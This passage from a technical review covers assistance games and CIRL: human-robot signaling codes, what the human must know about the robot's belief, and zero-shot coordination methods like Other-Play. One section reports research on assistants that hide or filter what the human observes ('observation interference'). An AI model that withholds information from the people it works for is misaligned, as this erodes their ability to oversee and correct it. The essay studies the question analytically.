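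The noise in these models affects only how the human chooses between actions. Her action values still come from the robot's actual plan, so she must know how the robot will respond to everything she might do. If she thought a flag meant 0 when the robot took it to mean 1, her mistakes would be systematic, and no value of β in this model describes them.

### One round of best replies

For some games, Lazarski and Fisac avoid searching the robot's plans at all. They start from a human who acts as if alone and build up four models, each responding to the one before:

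- H0 is a human who acts as if alone.
- R1 is a literal robot, which assumes that the human is H0.
- H2 is a pedagogic human, who chooses her best reply to R1.
- R3 is a pragmatic robot, which assumes that the human is H2.

The real robot acts as R3 and only simulates H0, R1 and H2. The paperclip example already included those three, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used it to prove that H2 can differ from H0.

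R1 faces a limit on what it can infer, however rational the human is. A perfectly rational H0 chooses at random among equally good actions. Let N(θ) be the number of actions that are best for θ. After seeing an action, R1's new belief is proportional to

b(θ) / N(θ)

for every θ for which that action is best, and 0 for every other θ. If the action is best for two goals that both seemed possible beforehand, R1 can't become certain of either. Lazarski (2026), in *One Step to Alignment*, a Princeton thesis, had already proved that such a limit exists.

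Lazarski and Fisac illustrate this with a block-building game. Two blocks already stand one on top of the other, and the human and then the robot each add one more, either at the side or on top. The human wants one of two shapes, which can be called wide and tall. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall one needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1:

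| Human's block, then robot's | Payoff if she wants wide | Payoff if she wants tall |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

H0 always starts at the side if she wants the wide shape, and chooses either position with equal probability if she wants the tall one. If b is the prior probability of wide, R1's belief in wide after a block at the side is therefore

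2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.2, this is only 1/3, so R1 puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human starts on top instead, R1 concludes that she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. Whenever b is below 1/3, she can't get the wide shape, whatever she does. Lazarski and Fisac call R1 "incorrigible" in this situation because she can't correct it.

H2 knows how R1 will respond, but that knowledge wouldn't help her here if R1 never erred. With b = 0.2, the wide shape would be impossible and the tall one certain, so both of her actions would be equally good for either goal. Lazarski and Fisac therefore have her assume that R1 sometimes picks the worse action. She then has a reason to start at the side if she wants the wide shape, in case R1 adds another block there, and on top if she wants the tall one. R3 can now tell the goals apart and completes the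 right shape every time, as long as the human is reliable enough to follow this code.

How reliable the human has to be depends on how much noise H2 expects from R1. With b = 0.2 and a noise parameter of 1 for R1, their formulas give R3 a belief in wide, after a block at the side, of 0.31 if the human's β is 1, 0.71 if it is 5, and 0.95 if it is 10. If H2 expects R1 to err very rarely, she gains little by choosing one action over the other, so a noisy human may not send a clear signal.

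The α-vectors give the solution more directly. If the robot always puts its block at the side, the human can get 2 for either shape by choosing where to put hers. This plan's vector is (2, 2), which no plan can beat, and the robot doesn't need to infer anything from her move. So the test is better evidence that R1's inference can do harm than that R3's inference is necessary.

### When one round is enough

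Lazarski and Fisac prove that R3 and H2 form an optimal pair for the whole game if two conditions hold:

- H2's best actions for each goal are different from her best actions for every other goal, so her action reveals θ.
- Sending the signal costs nothing. After any of these actions, the team can still earn as much as if the robot had known θ from the start.

They call such games action-separable. The proof is that a rational H2 reveals θ with her first action, and the team then earns what a fully informed team would earn, which is the most any policy pair can earn.

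Their algorithm checks the two conditions at the current state and belief, and returns H2's code if they hold. Its running time is proportional to |Θ| × |Aᴴ| × |Aᴿ|. With ten goals and four actions each for the human and the robot, this product is 160, whereas the original coordinator would have about 4.2 million choices. The algorithm also needs the values for a team that knows θ, which can be computed by solving an ordinary MDP.

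The flag game fails both conditions. Flagging lowers the payoff by 1, so the team can't match the payoff of a fully informed pair. One round of best replies also never leads the human to flag. With b = 0.4, H0 always works, so R1 learns nothing and guesses 0. H2 then gains nothing by flagging, so she always works too, and R3 again guesses 0. The resulting pair is worth 7, while the optimal pair is worth 10.6. The algorithm would detect the failure, because H2 takes the same action for both values of θ.

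Lazarski and Fisac leave open what to do when one action is best for several goals and so only partly reveals θ. They also tested the method only on simulated humans in the block-building game, so it isn't yet clear how many practical tasks are action-separable.

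## Why the human must know the robot's belief

In an optimal policy pair for a CIRL game, the human generally needs to know the robot's belief to predict how the robot will respond to her. A simulated human gets this belief from the program that runs her, but a real person has to learn it some other way.

The argument that she needs it has four steps:

1. The best rule for the human changes with the shared belief.
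2. She has to carry out the rule herself, because only she knows θ.
3. She therefore needs the shared belief, or the whole common history from which to compute it.
4. She can compute it only if she knows the robot's prior, sees everything the robot sees, and knows how the robot interprets her actions.

In a CIRL game, she has all of this by assumption. Lazarski and Fisac note that because both players know the prior, either can compute the robot's belief under any given human policy. Outside the model, any of these conditions can fail.

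In some games, the best rule is the same whatever the robot believes, so a human who knows the rule can ignore the belief. In Lazarski and Fisac's block-building game, for example, she should always start at the side for the wide shape and on top for the tall one. In the flag game, the best rule changes at b = 1/2, so she needs to know which value of θ the robot considers less likely, but not the exact value of b.

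### Misjudging the robot's prior

Suppose the robot's prior that θ = 1 is b = 0.4, which is also the true probability, but the human thinks the robot's prior is 0.6. She flags when θ = 0, the less likely value under a prior of 0.6. The robot expects her to flag when θ = 1, so it guesses 1 after a flag and 0 after work, and every guess is wrong. The team earns only the 1 unit she gets for working when θ = 1, so its expected payoff is 0.4, instead of the 10.6 it would be if she knew the robot's prior. If she had always worked and the robot had always guessed 0, they would have averaged 7.

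The size of her mistake matters less than whether it crosses 1/2:

| Robot's prior (correct) | Human's estimate of it | Expected payoff | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 10.95 | 10.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 10.6 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 10.51 |

An error of 0.4 costs nothing in the top row, while an error of 0.02 costs about 10 in the bottom one.

The human also has to know the robot's belief when that belief is wrong, because having the right probability does her no good unless the robot has it too. Suppose the true probability is 0.4 and both players think it is 0.6. They both use the code "flag on 0" and earn 10.4, only 0.2 below the best possible. If instead only the robot thinks it is 0.6 and the human knows the truth, she flags on 1, the robot takes a flag to mean 0, and the payoff is 0.6.

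Knowing the prior isn't enough for the human if the robot has since updated its belief based on her behavior. Suppose that before the game, with b = 0.4, she picks up a red pen instead of a blue one. Her choice is unrelated to θ, but the robot's model treats a red pen as twice as likely when θ = 1. The odds on θ = 1 go from 0.4 : 0.6 to 0.8 : 0.6, and the robot's belief rises to 4/7, or about 0.57. The human saw the same pen and knows the same prior. But if she doesn't realize that the robot updated its belief, she flags when θ = 1, the robot takes the flag to mean θ = 0, and the payoff is again 0.6.

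Errors like this can build up in a longer game. Malik and colleagues observe that the human's actions both depend on the robot's belief and influence it. If she misjudges that belief, she may choose an action that changes it in a way she doesn't expect, and then base her next action on an even worse estimate.

### A sensor the human can't see

Now let b = 1/2. Before the human moves, the robot gets a sensor reading x that equals θ with probability 0.8. The human knows how accurate the sensor is but doesn't see the reading.

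In the original game, the coordinator's hidden state was θ. It now has to be the pair (θ, x), because the robot's guess can depend on x and the coordinator doesn't see x:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **θ = 0** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **θ = 1** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The robot's prescription also changes from a single guess to a guess for each reading, so the robot has four possible prescriptions instead of two. If the robot took a new reading at every step and remembered them all, there would be 1,024 possible lists of readings after ten steps. The number of hidden states would then grow with each step, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it stays fixed in CIRL.

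For each of the human's rules, the coordinator finds the robot's best prescriptions:

| Human's rule | Robot's best reply | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always work | Guess the reading | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| Always flag | Guess the reading | 8 |
| Flag on 1 | Flag means 1, whatever the reading | 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 |
| Flag on 0 | Flag means 0, whatever the reading | 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 |

The best joint policy is worth 10.5, the same as the team could get without the sensor. Under this policy, the human uses one fixed code and the robot ignores the sensor's reading.

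If the human can see the reading, it becomes common information, like the public light in the earlier example. She can then flag whichever value the reading made less likely, so she flags only 20% of the time instead of half the time. The payoff is again 0.8 + 10 = 10.8. The sensor therefore adds 0.3 to the payoff if she can see its reading and nothing if she can't.

A hidden sensor can also do harm. Suppose the robot follows the policy that would be optimal if the reading were public. When x = 1 it takes a flag to mean 0, and when x = 0 it takes a flag to mean 1. The human, who can't see x, keeps to "flag on 1":

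- If θ = 0, she works. The reading is 0 with probability 0.8, and the robot then interprets her correctly.
- If θ = 1, she flags. The reading is 1 with probability 0.8, and the robot then takes her flag to mean 0. It is correct only if the sensor was wrong, which has probability 0.2.

The robot is right half the time overall, so the payoff is 0.5 + 5 = 5.5. A robot with no sensor would have earned 10.5 with the same human. The robot's private belief is more accurate than the prior, but the team does much worse because the robot uses that belief to interpret the human's actions.

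She can recover some of the loss if she knows that the robot switches codes. The robot's reading probably matches θ, whatever θ is, so the robot probably favors the true θ already and will interpret work as confirming it. Her best reply is to always work, which is worth 9. That is still 1.5 less than the team would get if the robot ignored its sensor.

With a sensor of accuracy q (at least 1/2), the team can get 10 + q if the human sees the reading and the larger of 10.5 and 1 + 10q if she doesn't. A sensor whose reading she can't see is useful only above 95% accuracy, when she can stop flagging and leave everything to the sensor. Letting her see the reading helps at every accuracy between 50% and 100%, and most at 95%.

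### Partially observable assistance games

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues study the general version of this problem in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. Their model keeps CIRL's shared reward and fixed θ, but the players might not see the world state or each other's actions. After each step, the human and the assistant get separate observations, whose probabilities depend on the new state and both actions. The model is as general as a two-agent Dec-POMDP, so finding an optimal pair of policies is NEXP-hard again.

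A human who knows the game and the assistant's fixed policy can provably form calibrated beliefs about the world, meaning that her probabilities are correct given what she has seen. The proof treats the assistant as part of her environment, which turns her problem into a single-agent POMDP. If the assistant changes its policy between rounds, she also needs to know its rule for changing. A calibrated prior over its possible policies is also enough.

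The sensor game shows that calibration isn't enough to restore the payoff. A human who knows θ can correctly give the robot's reading an 80% chance of matching θ, but she can't flag the value the reading has made less likely because she doesn't know which value that is.

Most of the paper is about whether a helpful assistant would ever hide things from the human. An action is *observation interference* if another action has the same effect on the state and the reward but gives her strictly more information. Here, "more information" means that she could produce the poorer observation from the richer one, by discarding detail or adding noise, without knowing the state.

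Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant has no private information, some optimal pair involves no interference. Any plan that works with the poorer observation also works with the richer one, since the human can ignore the extra detail. In their example, an assistant tries to install a software package and succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment that earns 1 if the package is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log she shouldn't run it, because the average result would be −0.5. With a log she runs it only after a success and averages 0.5, so the assistant should turn logging on, even though the log may reveal a failure.

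Private information changes this. Suppose the human is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her system. The assistant can't send messages, but it can remove entries from the list. In every optimal pair of policies, it removes some entries, and she can install one of the remaining versions. When actions are judged one at a time, removing an entry is interference, because a shorter list contains less information.

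The verdict changes if the human knows the policy behind the removals. If she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can infer from the short list which versions will work, which she couldn't do from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore define interference a second time, for whole policies, and prove that every game has an optimal pair of policies without it. The removals are also unnecessary if the assistant has a free and unlimited channel to the human, although Emmons and colleagues note that real messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

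An assistant can also interfere with what the human observes in order to learn her preferences. In another of their examples, a human picks one of two computers, both with ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose for her between an ordinary machine and one with graphics processors, and doesn't know which she prefers. If she picks the computer she likes better, the assistant doesn't learn this from her choice, so its best response is to make one of the two look like a graphics machine and see what she does. It wouldn't need to if she used her pick as a code for that preference, but both would already have to know the code. If they can communicate freely in both directions, they need neither the interference nor the code.

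The last reason for interference is human error, and it applies even when neither player has private information. A human must choose between two command options. One is worth nothing and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her a manual with the exact values or a summary that identifies only the better option. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she averages about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. With the manual, she chooses the worse option more often when only 1 unit is at stake, and the gain in accuracy when 7 are at stake is too small to compensate. This result depends heavily on the Boltzmann model.

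Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopping game with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The human sees one number for each product, and the assistant sees the other number for some of them. The assistant can hide products, and the human then chooses from the rest. Its best choice is to hide those with the lowest numbers on its side, counting any it can't see as 0.5. When it sees two of its five numbers, the average values for two extreme kinds of human work out as follows:

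| Products hidden | Human picks at random | Human picks the highest number she sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If the human picks at random, the assistant should hide four products and so make the choice itself. If she chooses carefully, it should hide only one, because each hidden product also wastes something she knew. The paper's simulations, which used programs as the humans and ran 30,000 trials per setting, show the same tradeoff for humans between these extremes. The paper also reports that the assistant gains nothing by hiding products when it has no private information, and has reason to hide more as it learns more.

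### Do people know what a robot has learned?

Experiments with people test something weaker than the argument requires. They measure whether a teacher knows roughly what a robot has learned, or whether understanding this better improves her teaching. None of the experiments below has people switch codes when the robot's belief crosses a threshold.

Without help, people often misjudge what an agent has learned. *Grounding Insight* (2026) analyzes 816 statements by people who had watched learning agents. Observers tended to equate visible success with learning, so they overlooked gradual improvement and sometimes concluded that the agent was learning nothing. People can also overestimate what an agent has learned. In *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019), novice teachers without guidance tended to underestimate how many demonstrations the robot needed.

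*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia et al., 2023) includes a direct test. Twelve people taught a robot arm to assemble a chair by physically correcting its movements. When they had only those movements to go on, they were wrong 35% of the time about which chair leg the robot was trying to attach. One person "corrected" a robot that was reaching for the leftmost leg by moving it to the rightmost. When a screen or an augmented-reality headset showed where the robot planned to move and whether it was confident, nobody made this mistake, and the robot placed the legs more accurately afterwards. With only 12 participants, the percentages are imprecise, but the difference is large. The displays showed the robot's next move, though, which is easier to understand than a probability distribution over goals.

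In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) consider a teacher who doesn't know the robot's prior. An ideal teacher in this position keeps a belief about the robot's belief. When she picks up an object to sort, the robot indicates which bin it expects her to choose, moving faster the more confident it is. She uses this to rule out some of the beliefs the robot might have. In simulations without the feedback, teachers substantially overestimated how much the robot had learned.

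Huang and colleagues then tested the idea with 87 people online and with others who taught a physical robot that looked toward the bin it expected. The feedback could improve both people's estimates of what the robot knew and the robot's accuracy. With the physical robot, the effects were stronger when people had been told what its gaze meant. Some people who hadn't been told took the gaze for an acknowledgment, or thought the robot was just looking where it needed to. A display of the robot's belief is itself a signal that the human has to know how to read.

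A robot can also reveal its belief through the questions it asks. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) compares a robot that chooses questions partly to reveal its belief with one that only tries to learn as much as possible. The second robot often asks about behavior far from what it has already learned, which can make it look more confused than it is. People found the first robot's questions more revealing and easier to answer, and didn't notice a significant difference in how well the two robots learned their preferences. This suggests that a robot may be able to reveal its belief without learning much less, but this is based on people's impressions.

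Teachers may also misunderstand how the robot learns. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) had 150 people teach a virtual robot to solve a puzzle. A language model compared each teacher's stated intentions with how the robot learned, and generated feedback on the mismatch. This feedback worked significantly better than feedback on the robot's performance or no feedback, and it reduced teachers' misconceptions about the robot's learning.

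The learner in *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) also models what the teacher thinks it knows. People taught it a rule for sorting cards. When their choices suggested that they had misjudged its knowledge, it told them what it thought they were teaching and which alternative it hadn't yet ruled out. The 30 people in the analysis chose more informative cards with this learner than with two simpler ones, and rated its feedback as more useful. But they were no more confident that they understood what it knew, and they played about as many unnecessary cards after it had learned the rule. The feedback seems to have improved their teaching without giving them a much better sense of what the learner believed.

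The closest match to the hidden sensor is a robot with several teachers, each of whom misses what the others taught. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) calls the resulting error in a teacher's picture of the robot teacher-model drift and measures it in bits. A lesson that rules out half of the reward functions the robot still considers possible is worth one bit, and one that rules out three quarters is worth two. If the teacher's picture lags behind by D bits, a lesson she expects to be worth B bits may provide as little as B − D. For instance, if another teacher has already taught a two-bit lesson in her absence, she may repeat it and teach the robot nothing.

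In their simulations, four teachers took turns. For a task with 20 features, the rounds needed to reach a set level of learning were roughly:

| Who chooses the lessons | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Teachers who always know the robot's belief | 16 |
| Teachers whom the robot corrects at the start of each turn | 19 |
| Teachers who know only their own lessons | 22 |
| The robot, by asking questions | 32 |

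The corrections recovered about half of what was lost to the drift. The robot chose each correction by comparing its own belief with its estimate of what the teacher thought it believed. A plain summary of the robot's belief didn't help when there were 20 or more features.

Mirenzi and Admoni also had 101 people teach a simulated robot to set a table, alternating with a simulated teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot ended up knowing more when people received the corrections than when they received no information or plain summaries, but the effects were small, at 0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations of the differences between conditions. Counting only the improvement during the participants' own turns, the corrections were still better than no information but not significantly better than the summaries. So telling people what the robot believes helps them, though much less clearly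 than it helps an ideal teacher.

### Could a habit replace the belief?

People often cooperate without calculating anyone's probabilities. In the version of the flag game with a public light, the human needs only a simple habit, which she could follow without knowing Bayes' rule: flag on 1 after red and on 0 after green.

The habit must still change with the history wherever the belief would change the best rule. Suppose b starts at 1/2 and the light flashes 19 times, each time showing the color that matches θ (green for 1, red for 0) with probability 0.6. Each green flash multiplies the odds on θ = 1 by 1.5, and each red one divides them by 1.5. The robot therefore considers θ = 1 more likely exactly when green flashes outnumber red ones. The human can play optimally without calculating the belief, by counting the flashes and flagging the value whose color has appeared less often. If she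 misses some flashes, or the robot sees some that she can't, this habit can fail just as the calculation can.

The human could instead ignore the history and always flag on 1. If the robot knows this, the team gets 11 − b, which is optimal when b is at most 1/2 and falls short by 2b − 1 when b is higher. At b = 0.6, the payoff is 10.4 instead of 10.6. Switching codes with the belief earns the extra 0.2 only if she judges the belief correctly, and a mistake reduces the payoff to 0.4. If she would get it wrong more than about 2% of the time, the team does better with the fixed code. At b = 0.9, the threshold is about 7%. The human must know the robot's belief to play the optimal pair, but a team that doubts she knows it may reasonably choose another pair. How much payoff the team gives up by doing so depends on the game. The loss is small here because an unnecessary flag lowers the payoff by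 only 1.

People could also arrive at a fixed habit through practice. In the repeated games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, which have no prior, the human's rule depends only on θ. In their method, she changes this rule rarely and the assistant adapts quickly to it. The two can therefore learn to work together without her ever tracking a belief, which partly supports the objection. But the method guarantees their performance only relative to the best fixed pair of rules. In the game with the light, even those rules would use one code for both colors and so fall short of the best policy.

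## Why the human must play the prescribed rule

In the flag game with b = 0.4, the robot's reply rule in the optimal pair is "flag means 1". When the robot follows this rule, the team averages 10.6 if the human flags on 1, but only 0.4 if she flags on 0.

The equivalence between the team and the coordinator guarantees only that some policy pair is worth as much as the coordinator's best policy, and that the players can carry out that pair if both follow it. It doesn't limit how badly the robot's policy can do if the human follows a different rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that finding an optimal pair isn't the same as "solving" a CIRL game, because a real robot faces coordination problems and uncertainty about its partner's strategy. The optimal pair is the best the players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human observed θ.

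Before the human observes θ, the players can only agree on a rule. If they could still talk freely afterwards, she could tell the robot θ and they wouldn't need a code. But a person who switches on a household robot already knows what she wants, and she and the robot usually haven't agreed on a rule beforehand.

### What the robot concludes from the wrong rule

The robot updates its belief by assuming that the human follows the prescribed rule. If that rule is "flag on 1", the robot becomes certain that θ = 1 when it sees a flag. If the human was flagging on 0, the robot now assigns probability 0 to the true value. No later evidence can correct this, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by a likelihood, so a probability of zero stays zero.

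Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Off-Belief Learning* that, in general, the value of a policy after a given history of observations is undefined until someone specifies which policy led to that history. A CIRL robot resolves this by assuming that its partner followed the prescribed rule.

A different failure occurs when the human does something the rule never prescribes. Suppose the robot expects "always work" and sees a flag. Then f₁ and f₀ are both 0, and the formula for the robot's belief gives 0/0. This case never arises in the coordinator's problem, because the prescription rules it out. The optimal policy therefore doesn't need to include an instruction for it, so the programmer has to add one.

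Giving every action a small probability avoids the 0/0, but it can make the robot unjustifiably confident. Suppose the model gives an unforeseen action a probability of one in a million if θ = 1 and one in a billion if θ = 0. Only the ratio affects the update, so with b = 0.4 the robot becomes more than 99.8% sure that θ = 1. Lazarski and Fisac expect a robot to lose confidence and stop acting when it sees something very unlikely under every goal. That seems sensible, but it requires a separate check on whether the model fits the human at all, which updating the probabilities of θ doesn't provide.

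### Would a rational human deviate?

A rational human who knows the robot's plan will choose the prescribed rule without being made to, because in an optimal pair each player's rule is a best reply to the other's. For example, if the robot takes a flag to mean 1 and b is 0.4, flagging on 1 earns the human 10.6, and none of her other rules earns more than 7.

The difficulty for the human is knowing the plan. If the game has a single optimal pair, she can calculate it and hope that the robot's designer did the same, but if it has several, she can't calculate which one the robot uses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this case in a footnote and leave it to future work. Garrido-Merchán writes that treating a common-payoff game as one decision problem over joint actions preserves the optimal value but loses the information about which of several optimal joint actions each agent will select.

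The flag game has two optimal pairs at b = 1/2:

| Human's rule | Robot takes a flag to mean 1 | Robot takes a flag to mean 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag on 1 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Flag on 0 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Always work | 6 | 6 |

If the two codes match with probability m, signaling is worth

10.5m + 0.5(1 − m) = 0.5 + 10m.

This is more than 6 only if m is above 0.55. Strangers who each pick a code by tossing a coin match half the time and average 5.5, so they would do better without signals. The human can guarantee 6 by always working, whichever code the robot uses. The robot can't guarantee 6 by ignoring her, because if she still flags half the time, the team gets 5.5.

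A single best pair makes coordination easier but does not guarantee it. At b = 0.4, the reverse code gives the team 10.4, and a human who suspects that the robot is using it should use it too. The team could also get 7 if she always works and the robot always guesses 0. The better code improves on that only if the robot uses it too with probability above 0.64.

### People who teach and people who don't

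A human may also deviate because she isn't thinking about the robot's inferences at all. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is worse: treating a teacher as someone who acts as if alone, or the reverse. They prove that in any common-payoff game the payoffs have this order, from best to worst:

1. a pedagogic human with a pragmatic robot
2. a pedagogic human with a literal robot
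3. a human who acts as if alone with a literal robot
4. a human who acts as if alone with a pragmatic robot.

The proof has three steps, and ties are possible at each. The pragmatic robot is the best reply to the pedagogic human, so the first pair does at least as well as the second. The pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as someone who acts as if alone, so the second pair does at least as well as the third. The literal robot is the best reply to someone who acts as if alone, so the third pair does at least as well as the fourth. The human doesn't have to be perfectly rational, as long as her teaching is no worse than not teaching.

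Lazarski and Fisac's block-building game provides a check. With a probability of 0.2 that the human wants the wide shape, and no random errors, the average payoffs are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Human acts as if alone** | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| **Human teaches** | 1.6 | 2 |

The pragmatic robot always adds its block at the side. That spoils the tall shape for a human who wanted it and started at the side, as she does half the time if she acts as if alone. In this game, the pragmatic robot is the better choice only if more than half of its users teach. So the ranking shows which mistake is worse, but a designer still has to know how people behave.

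Milli and Dragan therefore used data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant moved through a grid toward a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles of three colors, and each color was either safe or took away 2 points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. In the plain version of the task, participants earned a bonus for their own points. In the teaching version, they knew that another person would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would also earn a bonus for that person's points. Milli and Dragan gave the routes to a simulated literal robot and a simulated pragmatic one, and counted how often each picked the right reward function.

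As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the pragmatic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal one even with people who were teaching, although the difference wasn't significant. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot had done better than the literal one.

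Differences between people seem to be part of the explanation. The teaching model fit only 70.0% of the teachers better than the literal model did, and the literal model fit 89.7% of the others better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate in that simulation, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

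Giving the pragmatic robot a more realistic model, a mixture of teaching and not teaching, didn't help. Milli and Dragan suggest this is because a model that predicts people's actions better can still be worse for inferring their goals. In their example, the robot considers two goals equally likely and sees nine demonstrations. Three of these use an ambiguous action, once for the first goal and twice for the second. An accurate model gives this action a probability of 1/3 under either goal, so the robot stays at 50:50. A worse model doubles the probability under the second goal, so the robot favors that goal by two to one, which is the actual ratio in the three cases. The probability of getting all nine goals right is 1/8 with the accurate model and 4/27 (about 0.148) with the worse one. (The paper prints 8/81 for the second figure, which would reverse the result.) But the example depends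 on a bad prior. Six of the nine demonstrations were for the second goal, and a robot that knew this would have done equally well with the accurate model.

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, and so gives her more control over the outcome, however accurate the model of her is. Their game supports this for the wide shape, which she can get only with the pragmatic robot. But the table above shows that more control can come with a lower average payoff when she doesn't know how to use it. Their reply also doesn't explain the experimental result, since their own humans were simulated. The small pilot study by Malik and colleagues did favor the pragmatic robot in its hardest task, so the evidence from people is limited and mixed.

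### Conventions that strangers don't share

Researchers who train teams of programs run into the same problem on a larger scale. In self-play, a program learns by playing with copies of itself, and the copies can settle on any signaling code that works. Cross-play pairs programs from separate training runs. The goal of zero-shot coordination is to do well in such pairings without having practiced together.

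*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two players each choose a lever and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but two separately trained programs match only one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11. Strangers should both choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can single out.

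Their method, Other-Play, finds such choices by using the game's symmetries. A symmetry φ is a relabeling of states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine equal levers. Training then maximizes

E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ],

where J is the team's expected payoff and φ is drawn at random from all the symmetries. Each player thus learns to cooperate with a partner who may have made every arbitrary choice differently. Hu and colleagues prove that if designers can't agree on labels, no learning method they could all adopt does better than Other-Play, and none of them gains by switching to another method alone.

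In the flag game at b = 1/2, swapping the two values of θ along with the robot's two guesses is a symmetry. The swap turns "flag means 1" into "flag means 0", so either code averages 5.5 under Other-Play's objective. Always working is worth 6, so Other-Play chooses it over signalling. At b = 0.4, the swap changes the probabilities and is no longer a symmetry. The objective is then the ordinary payoff, and the pair worth 10.6 maximizes it.

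For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used permutations of the five colors. They trained 12 programs with each method. Those trained by ordinary self-play averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with themselves and 2.52 with one another. In one failure, a program hinted a color to mean "discard your first card" and its partner took this to mean "play your second". Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Also training the programs to predict which cards were playable raised it to 22.07.

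Twenty people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, also played one game each with an Other-Play program and one with a strong self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play program and 9.15 with the self-play program, and the Other-Play program scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks. The self-play program had averaged 20.99 with versions of itself trained from different random starting points, so a program can score well with such partners and still score badly with people.

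Other-Play requires the designers to agree on the method, though perhaps not on the details. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained 22 variants of it on Yokai, another cooperative card game, and kept the 11 that played well with themselves. Cross-play scores averaged 4.89 within a variant and 4.85 between variants. This is encouraging, although one team wrote all the variants and tested them on only one game.

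The method also requires a list of the game's symmetries. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) removes that requirement by rewarding randomness during training. If the reward is large enough, a basic form of policy learning provably reaches the same joint policy from any starting point, and that policy respects every symmetry. This approach set a record for cross-play in Hanabi, but in some games it can't learn the best of the symmetric policies.

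Respecting symmetry can also leave the players with no basis for choosing. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two players must pick the same one of five equivalent cards. Other-Play stops each player from always picking green, for example, but gives neither a reason to pick any particular card, so their independent choices match one time in five. The paper's method lets each program see where its partner is looking before both choose, which improved cross-play in this game and two harder ones. People often do something similar, but it takes time and a channel that both players can see.

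### A fallback that needs no code

In off-belief learning, the method from the 2021 paper by Hu and colleagues, a program interprets its partner's past actions as if a fixed policy had chosen them, while assuming that everyone will play well from now on. If the fixed policy is random, an action reveals only what the rules of the game make it reveal. A hint that a card is green still shows that it is green, but not that the partner wants it played. The resulting policy is unique, so separately trained programs should end up with the same one. Each further level uses the previous level's policy to interpret past actions, which lets programs again infer more than the rules reveal, in a controlled way.

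These are the average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column shows play with a program that imitates human games from an online site:

| Training method | With itself | Cross-play | With the human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

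Level 1 scores about three points lower when paired with itself, but five points higher than Other-Play when paired with the imitator. Even at level 4, the score with the imitator is seven points below the cross-play score. The imitator's own weakness may explain some of this gap, since it averaged only 17.46 with copies of itself in the three-player game.

Hu and colleagues also invented a small game, Cat and Dog, that has a safe alternative to signaling. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess scores 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can leave a light off or turn it on without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. She can also end the game and score 1, and Bob can decline to guess and score 0.5. The pair scores 10 if they use the same code for the light, −10 if their codes differ, and 5 if Alice removes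 the wall. Using the light is therefore better on average than removing the wall only if the codes match with probability above 0.75. Programs trained by self-play scored 10 in about half of the cross-play pairings and −10 in the rest, while level 1 of off-belief learning always removed the wall.

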